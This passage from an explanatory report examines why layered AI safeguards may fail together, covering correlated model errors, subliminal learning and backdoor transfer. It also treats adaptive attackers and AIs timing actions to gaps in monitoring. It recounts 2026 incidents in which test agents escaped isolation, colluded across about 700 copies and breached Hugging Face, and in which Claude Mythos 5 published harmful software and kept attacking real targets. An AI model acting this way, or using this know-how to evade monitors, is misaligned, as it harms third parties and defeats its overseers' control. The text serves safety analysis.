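The company could avoid this particular problem by building its filters on another developer's base model. But the two base models may have learned from much of the same public text, and the two developers may have trained them on the same published attacks.

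The layers can also share written rules, as Anthropic's input and output classifiers did. Suppose a company's list of forbidden subjects includes nerve agents but omits a pesticide that is almost as poisonous. The company trains the assistant to answer questions about the pesticide and trains the classifiers to let them through. Its human raters also follow the list, so they approve the answers. Every layer then has the same hole, and the final test misses it because the company uses the same list to decide what counts as a failure.

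Even with a better list, raters can only mark down what they recognise. If none of them knows any toxicology, they may approve a dangerous answer that sounds like gardening advice. Any layer trained on their ratings will learn the mistake too.

A single model can also give several layers the same weakness. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models now write training data, filter the text that other models learn from, label which answers are better and judge the results. A company might use one older model to write examples for the classifiers, grade the assistant's refusals and score the final test. If the knitting pattern fools that model, its mistake affects the training of all three layers and the test that should have caught it.

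Access controls have much less in common with these layers. Someone who has learned to disguise requests as knitting patterns still needs an account, and the disguise won't help them pass a check that they work at a real laboratory. Likewise, a forged letter of employment doesn't make a classifier less accurate. But if the company saves money by having a language model read the letters, an applicant who can manipulate the company's models with clever wording may get past the identity check in the same way.

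Two safeguards that share a base model don't necessarily fail together. Anthropic's probe depends completely on the model it protects, but adding it to an external classifier still helped more than adding a second external classifier. Whether safeguards fail together may sometimes depend more on what they inspect than on which model they came from.

### How much a shared cause changes the result

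If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests when tested separately, and their failures are independent, only 0.1% of harmful requests will get past all three. Shared causes of failure can raise that percentage.

Imagine first that a faulty software update switches off all three layers for 5% of the year, or about 18 days. During those days every layer misses everything, which accounts for half of its 10% miss rate. To bring the average up to 10%, each layer has to miss about 5.3% of requests during the rest of the year, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10. If the layers fail independently when the update isn't causing trouble, the chance that a harmful request gets past all three is:

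0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.050, or about 5.0%

Almost all of that comes from the 18 days, when the three layers might as well not exist.

The other calculation doesn't need anything to break. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are hard to recognise, and each layer misses 70% of those. For an average of 10%, each layer has to miss about 3.3% of the easier requests, since 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.033 is about 0.10. Suppose also that the layers fail independently within each group, so if one layer misses a hard request, the next is no more likely to miss it than any other hard request. The combined miss rate is then:

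0.1 × 0.7³ + 0.9 × 0.033³ ≈ 0.034, or about 3.4%

This is 34 times the rate for independent layers because the layers all do badly on the same requests, even though no layer has affected another.

The table extends the calculations to other numbers of layers, each with a separate miss rate of 10%.

| Layers | Independent failure | Common cause 5% of the time | 10% of requests are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
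| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| 10 | One in ten billion | 5.0% | 0.3% |

A company with two layers could hardly distinguish the last two columns from its combined miss rate, but the two problems need different remedies. Adding layers of the same quality gradually reduces the number of hard requests that get through, but even ten layers don't help if an update disables all of them. To prevent that, the company would have to fix its updates or add a layer that the update can't reach.

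If hard requests are the problem, the company should look for a layer that catches more of them. Improving the existing layers on easy requests would barely help. Halving the number of easy requests each layer misses would lower its own miss rate from 10% to 8.5%, but the combined miss rate would still be about 3.4%.

These percentages are invented, and a real system could easily have both problems. The combined rate also depends on who sends the requests, since an attacker who sent only hard ones would get about 34% of them through.

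### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several people or teams separately write a program for the same task. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. This method can be very reliable if the versions fail independently, and engineers had commonly assumed that separately written programs would.

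Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that would read radar data and decide whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification but were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then gave all 27 programs the same million tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

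Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests if their failures had been independent. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

The failures of some pairs of programs overlapped almost completely. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. The students had learned to program at opposite ends of the country, so a shared classroom can't explain the overlap.

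The specification doesn't seem to have caused the shared mistakes either, because researchers had already corrected it after an earlier experiment. Many of the mistakes came from gaps in the students' understanding of the problem. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is zero if the other two are on the same side of it and 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

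Knight and Leveson suggested that different programmers make mistakes on the same parts of a problem because those parts are harder, like the hard requests in the second calculation. They also suggested that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If an AI company fixes every jailbreak its testers find, the remaining holes may increasingly be ones that its engineers and testers all overlook, and those could be in the same place in several layers of safeguards.

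Having several versions may still help. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same test, so a majority vote among all of them would have been right every time. Knight and Leveson concluded only that such systems may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. They also warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Theirs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long, much shorter than most real-time systems.

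Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the result, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for software that has to be extraordinarily reliable, because its failures are too rare. *CivicShield*'s method of multiplying miss rates has the same problem. If seven layers really let through only one attack in ten million, researchers would need tens of millions of attacks to see more than a few failures.

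N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). A company can now get 27 versions from a model in an afternoon. But those versions may well have more in common than the students' programs did, since they would all come from the same training.

### Alignment methods that depend on the same conditions

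Dung and Mai warn about techniques that always fail together. To find out which ones might, they checked seven ways of aligning an AI system against seven conditions that could defeat them. They based their verdicts on published research and their own reasoning, not on a new experiment.

Three of the methods teach a model through feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they rate highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model does much of the rating, following written rules. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor.

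The other four work differently. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person chooses the winner. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It includes circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues combined with data filtering. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person divides a difficult task into easier parts for AI systems to solve, uses the results to train a better system, and repeats the process.

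The table gives Dung and Mai's verdicts on whether each condition could defeat each method.

| Method | Developers won't pay the cost | Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | The model learns early to pretend it is aligned | AI systems collude | Narrow training causes wide misbehaviour | Checking work is as hard as doing it | The model draws dangerous lessons from alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
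| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

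RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows. RLHF differs only on collusion, because its feedback comes from people rather than another AI system. A developer who used all three would still be exposed to five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to how developers usually make models. All three methods adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and they work only if somebody can judge its answers.

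The methods that share the most weaknesses are also the cheap ones. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect them to be expensive or to produce less capable systems. Companies under commercial pressure are therefore likely to choose the cheap methods. Debate and representation engineering would make a better pair because, between them, they avoid nearly all the conditions in the table. The exception is that a model might draw dangerous lessons from its alignment training. But according to Dung and Mai, nobody has yet shown that debate can work as part of training a state-of-the-art language model.

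A "yes" in the table means only that a method has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, which could be 5% or 95%. Two methods with the same "yes" might also fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai deliberately chose general conditions that might affect many methods, so some overlap was almost inevitable. A list of more specific weaknesses would have made the methods look more varied.

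The paper's table doesn't always match its text. The table lists as "unclear" whether extreme or sudden gains in ability could defeat Scientist AI, but the text includes this among the method's weaknesses. The table also rules out deception and collusion for iterated amplification, although according to the text, systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two and looks much less attractive as an extra layer.

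Dung and Mai describe their analysis as "highly exploratory and uncertain". They left out monitoring, safety testing and governance to concentrate on methods that shape a model, but they consider the omitted measures promising additions because they work so differently. The table therefore gives reason to doubt that several kinds of training amount to several layers, but it can't show how often a filter misses the requests that a trained model fails to refuse.

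One experiment shows that different kinds of training can fail together. Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model behave badly when its prompt contained a particular trigger. They then tried to remove it with RLHF, with training on examples of good answers, and with adversarial training, which uses examples designed to provoke bad behaviour. These methods could fail even when combined.

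### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that buying an assistant and its filters from different companies may do less to avoid shared weaknesses than a developer would expect. They examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. They also had 20 models rate how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched.

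On the first leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the second, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often.

More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion about more capable models, with a measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. According to Kim and colleagues, the measure was designed to separate similarity from accuracy, since two excellent models will agree on many questions because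 both are right. A company that replaces a mediocre filter with a better one could therefore gain accuracy but lose some of the benefit of having two different models.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't reliably avoid shared weaknesses. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

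However, these figures measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they don't translate directly into joint failure rates for filters. A filter can usually only block or allow a request, so two filters that miss the same harmful request make the same mistake. The important figure for filters is how often both are wrong.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) comes closer to answering that question. Of more than 12,000 exam questions, all 37 models in the study got 160 wrong. Even if every model had missed 80% of the questions, independent errors would have left only about three that they all missed. The 160 presumably include some very hard questions, and perhaps some whose official answer is wrong. Either would make the models fail together, but mistakes in the answer key would exaggerate their shared weakness.

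In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

This last figure is encouraging for layered filters because, in the Swiss cheese model, one filter that recognises a harmful request can block it even if the other 14 miss it. But each filter can also block harmless requests.

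Kim and colleagues' study of hiring shows the combined effect of such decisions. It assumed that each firm used a model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor matches for the job, so the difference may not all be error, but it is far too large to treat the 20 models as independent.

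Correlated mistakes cause a more direct problem when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues used some of the models as judges and compared their verdicts with the correct answers. Each judge tended to overestimate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. A developer that uses its best model to grade a weaker assistant could therefore get a score that is too high. Comparing some of the grades with the verdicts of knowledgeable people would help reveal the error, provided those people don't start from the model's answer.

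None of these studies used questions designed to defeat a safeguard, and a model can be poor at Colombian law but good at recognising a request for a weapon. Even so, their results make it unsafe to assume that two models will have different weaknesses just because different companies made them.

### When a weakness passes from one model to another

Related models can also acquire the same traits through training data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues named this "subliminal learning" in 2025. In the standard experiment, as Feng and colleagues describe it, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format, then train a "student", made from the same base model, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often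 names the owl.

If this can happen with safeguards, filtering the training data would offer less protection. Suppose a company builds an assistant and a classifier from the same base model, then uses the assistant to write thousands of example conversations for training the classifier. Even if staff carefully removed every example that looked suspicious, the classifier might still acquire any hidden bias the assistant had from the examples that remained. However, the experiments so far have mostly involved preferences such as a liking for owls, which are very different from a blind spot about explosives.

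*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a teacher model could pass on a useful skill rather than a preference. The teacher had learned to count the letters in words, but its students were trained on its answers to general instructions, not to letter-counting questions. A student with the same base model as the teacher improved by as much as 32.5 percentage points at counting letters, to 59.8%. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, practically the same as its control at 9.3%. That second model was capable of learning the skill, because direct training raised its score to 80.9%. The study also reports that backdoors can pass between models this way, which is more worrying for a company that builds its filters and assistant from one base model.

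Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it depends on LoRA, a widely used shortcut that trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. The effect was strongest when that set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they retrained the entire model.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended heavily on context. In the strongest result from one set of tests, a student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training. Without that instruction, it did so in about 13%, not far above the 9% for an untrained model. This might limit the danger for an assistant that works under many different instructions, but it is less reassuring for a classifier, which may well have the same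 opening instruction in training and in use.

Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison but chose the best training speed separately for each size of LoRA. The smallest versions now transferred the preference most strongly. After training on about 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest LoRA named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully retrained student. Full retraining could also transfer the preference but needed far more data. AI companies generally have more data than a university laboratory, and Feng and colleagues found that more unique examples made the effect stronger.

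Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also produced the effect by retraining an entire model, though a very small one with 160 million parameters. They also looked for the features that teacher and student had to share. For each pair of models, they counted the students that ended up preferring the teacher's animal more strongly than any comparison student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students in one family of models met this test, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points among those students. When the two models came from different families, only 14% did, with a typical increase of 2.5 points.

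The transfer can therefore happen without a shared base model, but a shared base makes it much more likely and much stronger. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's numbers pushes the student in a similar direction. Part of that direction is specific to the model, so the same push has less effect on a student with a different base.

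Removing the signal from the data is difficult because it may not be in any single example. In one test, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only how often each number appeared. Among the small models they tested from one family, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, compared with 5% to 36% in another family. A reviewer reading the lists one at a time would have found nothing to remove, since the signal was in how often each number appeared across thousands of lists.

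A related effect may have a simpler explanation. In what researchers call phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference for something such as the United Kingdom answers ordinary instructions instead of continuing lists of numbers. A filter removes any answer that mentions the target of the preference, and a language model told what to look for then removes answers with subtler signs of it. The preference can still reach students from other model families. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found faint traces of the preference in the remaining answers, which people and language models could often identify by reading them. In that case, the filters had missed a detectable signal.

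The distinction affects what a company should do. It can improve a filter that misses faint traces and have someone other than the model's developers check the data, but neither step would help much against a signal spread thinly over thousands of harmless examples. Building the classifier from a different base model seems the better precaution against such a signal, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the two models will still make some of the same mistakes.

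Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents that put statements about the preferred animal at the end, and others on documents that put them at the beginning. Both groups were about equally biased when tested directly, but the first group passed on the preference much more strongly. A company that wants to know what its assistant might pass on to its filters would therefore have to examine how it trained the assistant, as well as how the assistant behaves.

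## Does the picture hold when something searches for the holes?

The Swiss cheese model is much less reassuring when an opponent can look for the holes. Reason didn't think accidents were random, but in the hospitals he wrote about, nothing was trying to cause one. A ward may be short of staff at three in the morning, and a patient may happen to need help then. An adaptive opponent, meaning a person or an AI system that adjusts its behaviour to the safeguards it meets, would wait for the staff shortage before acting. Layers can still help against such an opponent, mostly by slowing it down and giving people chances to notice it. How much they help depends on things the picture leaves out, such as how many attempts the opponent gets and whether anyone acts on the alarms.

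### A small chance, repeated many times

The simplest thing an opponent can do is try again. If three independent layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, a single request has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. Suppose somebody makes 1,000 attempts, and each has that same chance whatever happened to the others. The chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%, so:

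P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or about 63%

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success if each has a 0.1% chance | The same if each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A fourth independent layer of the same quality would reduce the chance per attempt to 0.01%, but somebody who made ten times as many attempts would again have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Having to type 10,000 messages by hand is a serious obstacle, but a program can write and send them automatically, perhaps at only modest expense.

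Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same message 1,000 times is no better than sending it once if the filters always give it the same score. But a person who changes the message after each refusal may do better than 63%, because they can learn something from the refusals about what the filters block. Two developers could therefore measure the same 0.1% failure rate on a fixed set of requests and face very different risks, depending on how much their systems reveal and how soon they stop somebody who keeps trying.

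An attacker can also choose what to send and where. A filter's score is an average over the requests in a test, and an attacker has no reason to send the same mix. In the earlier calculation with hard and easy requests, sending only hard ones made an attacker about ten times as likely to succeed. The attacker may find a route with fewer layers. Ten filters on a chatbot don't stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, and excellent computer security won't help much against an AI that can cause a catastrophe through biology alone.

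*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that layered filters held up well against ordinary attacks but did far worse against an attack designed for layered defences. The researchers still consider defence in depth a sound principle.

### When the model itself is the hazard

So far the opponent has been a person outside the system who wants to misuse a model, and the model's safety training has been one of the slices in the way. The picture changes if the model itself pursues an aim that its developer doesn't want. The aim doesn't have to be ambitious. In reward hacking, for example, a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task, such as looking up the answer instead of working it out.

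If the trained model is what searches for the holes, it is both a slice and the source of the hazard. The arrow would then start inside one of the slices, rather than outside the cheese as in Reason's drawing.

This makes it easy to count a protection twice. Suppose a developer believes that its training goes wrong for one model in 100, and that its monitor would miss one in ten harmful actions by such models. If each badly trained model attempts one harmful action, the chance that a given model does harm unnoticed is 1% × 10%, or one in 1,000. If the developer calls the hazard rare because training usually works, and then also counts training as a slice that stops 99% of it, the answer becomes one in 100,000. This second figure is wrong because the hazard exists only in models whose training has already failed, so training can't also stop it.

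The monitor's failure rate may also be wrong, because the monitor has to work on precisely the models whose training has failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers deliberately trained such a model, using 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other simulated systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. If this holds more widely, monitoring is more likely to fail when training has failed, and multiplying their separate failure rates will make the system look safer than it is.

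If a developer penalises a model during training whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to avoid the flag instead of the bad behaviour. Careless use of a better monitor could therefore make the model harder to monitor. Anthropic says it adapted the classifier it now uses in training to avoid encouraging such evasion.

### Many weak layers or one strong one?

Some people think layering is the wrong response to a capable opponent. In the forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argues that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and aim at the weakest point of each. With enough skill, it may get past any number of weaker layers with very little extra effort. Chris Leong, commenting on the post, compared weak layers to a line of six children in front of a tank. In OscarD's example, consumer firewalls and antivirus programs won't stop a state's hackers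 however many of them a company installs, so the company would do better to build one highly secure layer.

The disagreement is partly about what a failure rate means. Multiplying failure rates makes sense if whether each layer stops an attack is a matter of luck, so that every extra layer makes the attack less likely to succeed. In OscarD's argument, layers are more like fences, and only the highest one matters. Someone who can jump one and a half metres will clear ten one-metre fences, but not a single two-metre fence.

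AI safeguards seem to have some of both properties. The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack was a much higher fence than the other six safeguards. Yang's text-matching rules stopped different things from the language models they backed up, though they weren't a higher fence. But Yang's test had no attacker, and OscarD expects weak layers to fail against a capable one.

Another commenter, zeshen, rejected the choice, writing that people in safety engineering don't usually trade one good barrier for several poor ones, but add a second barrier because even an excellent one might fail. OscarD replied that budgets are limited, so money spent on one layer isn't available for another. Both points are right. It makes sense to put something behind a strong barrier, but not to neglect the strong barrier in order to add more layers.

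OscarD also gives the best arguments for weak layers. Even a layer that can't stop an attacker may delay them, raise an alarm, or make the attack require more resources, and the delays add up across layers.

An invented example shows how much detection can matter. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure carries a 1% chance that the company notices and shuts the attacker out permanently. The attacker's chance of ever getting through is only about 9%, even with unlimited attempts planned, because being caught is about ten times as likely as succeeding on each attempt. If the attacker can open ten accounts that the company fails to connect, the chance rises to about 61%. Detection and access controls therefore depend on each other much more than two neighbouring slices in the drawing do.

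Extra time helps only if the defenders use it. For example, if Anthropic didn't keep repairing its classifiers against weapons misuse, the classifiers would only delay an attacker who had months available.

It is hard to know that a single barrier is strong, since even carefully checked software can contain an undiscovered flaw. When a developer has to argue that a superintelligent AI is aligned, OscarD would much prefer one strong argument that people can check step by step to several vague ones, but he admits that such arguments are hard to find and that even a good one may contain a mistake. Adding layers, though, makes a system harder to understand, and the connections between them give an attacker more to exploit.

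His last worry is that aligning a superintelligent AI may seem so difficult that most researchers build small defensive layers instead, and nobody solves the main problem. That could happen, though he didn't ask anyone to change what they work on. A sensible compromise is to build at least one layer that a capable opponent would find very hard to beat, and use layers that are easier to build mainly as alarms.

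### Could an AI make the failures coincide?

Safeguards that fail independently may still not stop an AI that can choose when to act. If two monitors are each out of service 10% of the time, independently of each other, both will be down about 1% of the time, or roughly 15 minutes a day. An accident at a random moment has a one in 100 chance of falling within those 15 minutes. An AI that can tell when both monitors are down can wait until then and get through every time, even though the monitors still fail independently.

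Participants in online discussions of AI safety have called this the main difficulty with the Swiss cheese model, since a capable AI could make an unlikely combination of failures likely. OpenAI writes in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident that AI agents can combine flaws, passwords and permissions into routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". Several copies of a model can also divide the search for weaknesses among themselves, and Dung and Mai list collusion between AI systems among the conditions that could defeat alignment methods.

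OpenAI nevertheless concludes that companies need more independent controls, because agents would have to defeat all of them at once. This is reasonable as long as finding a gap in every control is difficult. OpenAI also recommends extra protection for the systems that run the controls, which an AI might otherwise attack directly. It also plans to add deceptive tripwires. If an AI can't tell a real gap from a trap, waiting for a gap becomes riskier.

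Some people who accept the objection still think the Swiss cheese model is useful for now. They expect AI to improve gradually, so there should be a period when systems are capable enough to cause trouble but can't reliably line up the holes. Developers could use that period to find weaknesses through small failures instead of a catastrophic one.

Gradual progress helps only if repairs keep pace with it. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it paused all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%, ranging from broken tasks to opportunities for cheating. The pause shows that a company can catch up if it is willing to stop, but Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for too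 long.

### The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

Two sets of incidents in 2026 tested the Swiss cheese picture against real opponents, although these were AI agents being evaluated, not spies or terrorists. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

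OpenAI had deliberately left out several layers. It wanted to measure what the models could do at their best, so it ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. The agents also lacked the more detailed instructions about staying within bounds that OpenAI gives its public coding product, and the second model that reviews that product's risky actions. This left isolation from the internet as the main safeguard.

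That isolation had several parts, including a sealed environment for each agent and controls on outgoing network traffic. But many of the agents obtained software packages through one internal service, using a shared credential. OpenAI meant the service to reduce the agents' contact with the outside world. Instead, weaknesses in it undermined both the barrier to the internet and the separation between agents.

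METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The two reports only partly confirm each other, because OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report and METR's remit did not include checking OpenAI's own account.

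Cooperation on this scale makes the repeated-attempts calculation too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that one attempt's success doesn't help the others. An agent that finds a hole can tell the rest. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone.

Some of the alarms worked. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages it shouldn't have been able to send. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that nobody needed to stop it. An alert on 5 July led OpenAI to shut down the compromised service, withdraw the shared credential from new work and block some of the weaknesses. It restarted cyber tests on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face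 took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't link it to its own agents until 20 July.

Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't realise how significant the messages between agents were. The weakness here came after the alarm, when people had to decide what it meant, whereas in a Swiss cheese drawing a monitor has done its job once it raises the alarm.

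OpenAI has since tested which missing layers would have helped. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software around its public products made a model over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. A monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and OpenAI now uses this monitor much more widely.

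These results suggest that the missing layers were good ones, but a hundredfold reduction may still not be enough. Applied directly to the 700 agents in the attack, it would leave seven. Those seven might have achieved nothing without the others, or one might have been enough. The tests of the reviewing model and the monitor also used recordings of agents that hadn't faced those safeguards. Agents that regularly faced them might behave differently, especially if their training rewarded them for getting past obstacles.

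OpenAI now asks for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for each thing a company wants to protect. For its own riskier research, it is adding two separate layers of network isolation. It also expects staff who receive the most serious alerts from its reasoning monitors to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule may matter more than the added controls, because in June on-call staff traced the suspicious activity to the test and still let it continue.

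### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, and it soon found similar problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A wider search later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic named the partner in the first three as Irregular.

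Anthropic had also switched off its usual classifiers and misuse monitoring, though the models in the first three incidents kept their safety training. The test environments should have had no internet connection, but they had one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, and neither company noticed. Nobody had checked every possible connection before the tests began or watched the logs in real time, and the instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. Anthropic later wrote that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

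The error also weakened a second layer. The instructions wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and a model that believed this had some reason to treat a real company's website as part of the exercise. The same mistake therefore removed the barrier and made the models less likely to recognise that it was gone. A developer who checked the network and the instructions separately could easily overlook this common cause.

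In July, Anthropic thought this largely explained the incidents, and called them closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment. It withdrew that judgement six weeks later. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic says it had relied too much on the models' own statements about what they believed. It now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

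In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site. Fifteen real systems installed it before the site's security checks removed it about an hour later. One of those systems was itself a safeguard, belonging to a company that scans such software for danger. Anthropic then re-ran the model from various points in the test with clearer evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged that harm was more likely but continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The false statement about the internet therefore can't fully explain the model's behavior.

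The alignment layer appeared to work once, when an internal research model realised that its target was real and ended its attack. In July, Anthropic took some encouragement from this. But when researchers re-ran the model from earlier points, it usually carried on attacking, so the layer was less reliable than the one success had suggested.

A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute gives more evidence that Mythos 5's behaviour didn't depend on the misconfiguration, because the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports on reviews published in October 2026. The model tried and failed to get malicious code into a real software project. In the investigation that followed, it often continued after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic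 replayed the test from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

Anthropic also tested whether other layers would have stopped the three main incidents. The classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked all three, and those designed to stop dangerous actions by its coding agents would have blocked two. New monitors that can intervene in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

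That last result is the clearest example of a model acting as both slice and hazard. Mythos 5's biased reasoning weakened the model's own restraint and then misled the monitor meant to compensate. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to escape oversight. A flaw in one slice can therefore open a hole in the next without any intent to deceive, and a shared base model needn't be the cause.

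The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as one problem with a supplier rather than four independent failures by models. That correctly explains why the models could reach the internet, but not why they kept going or why different models behaved differently once online. Anthropic has addressed both the access and the models' conduct by setting stricter rules for its partners and adding tests for biased and reckless behaviour.

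The incidents also show how repetition can make a rare event likely. In its first review, Anthropic found harmful access in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. A developer that examined 1,000 typical runs would probably have seen nothing wrong. But four of the six were runs of the same test and hit the same company, so anyone who repeated that test would have faced a much higher risk than average.

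### The two cases drawn as slices

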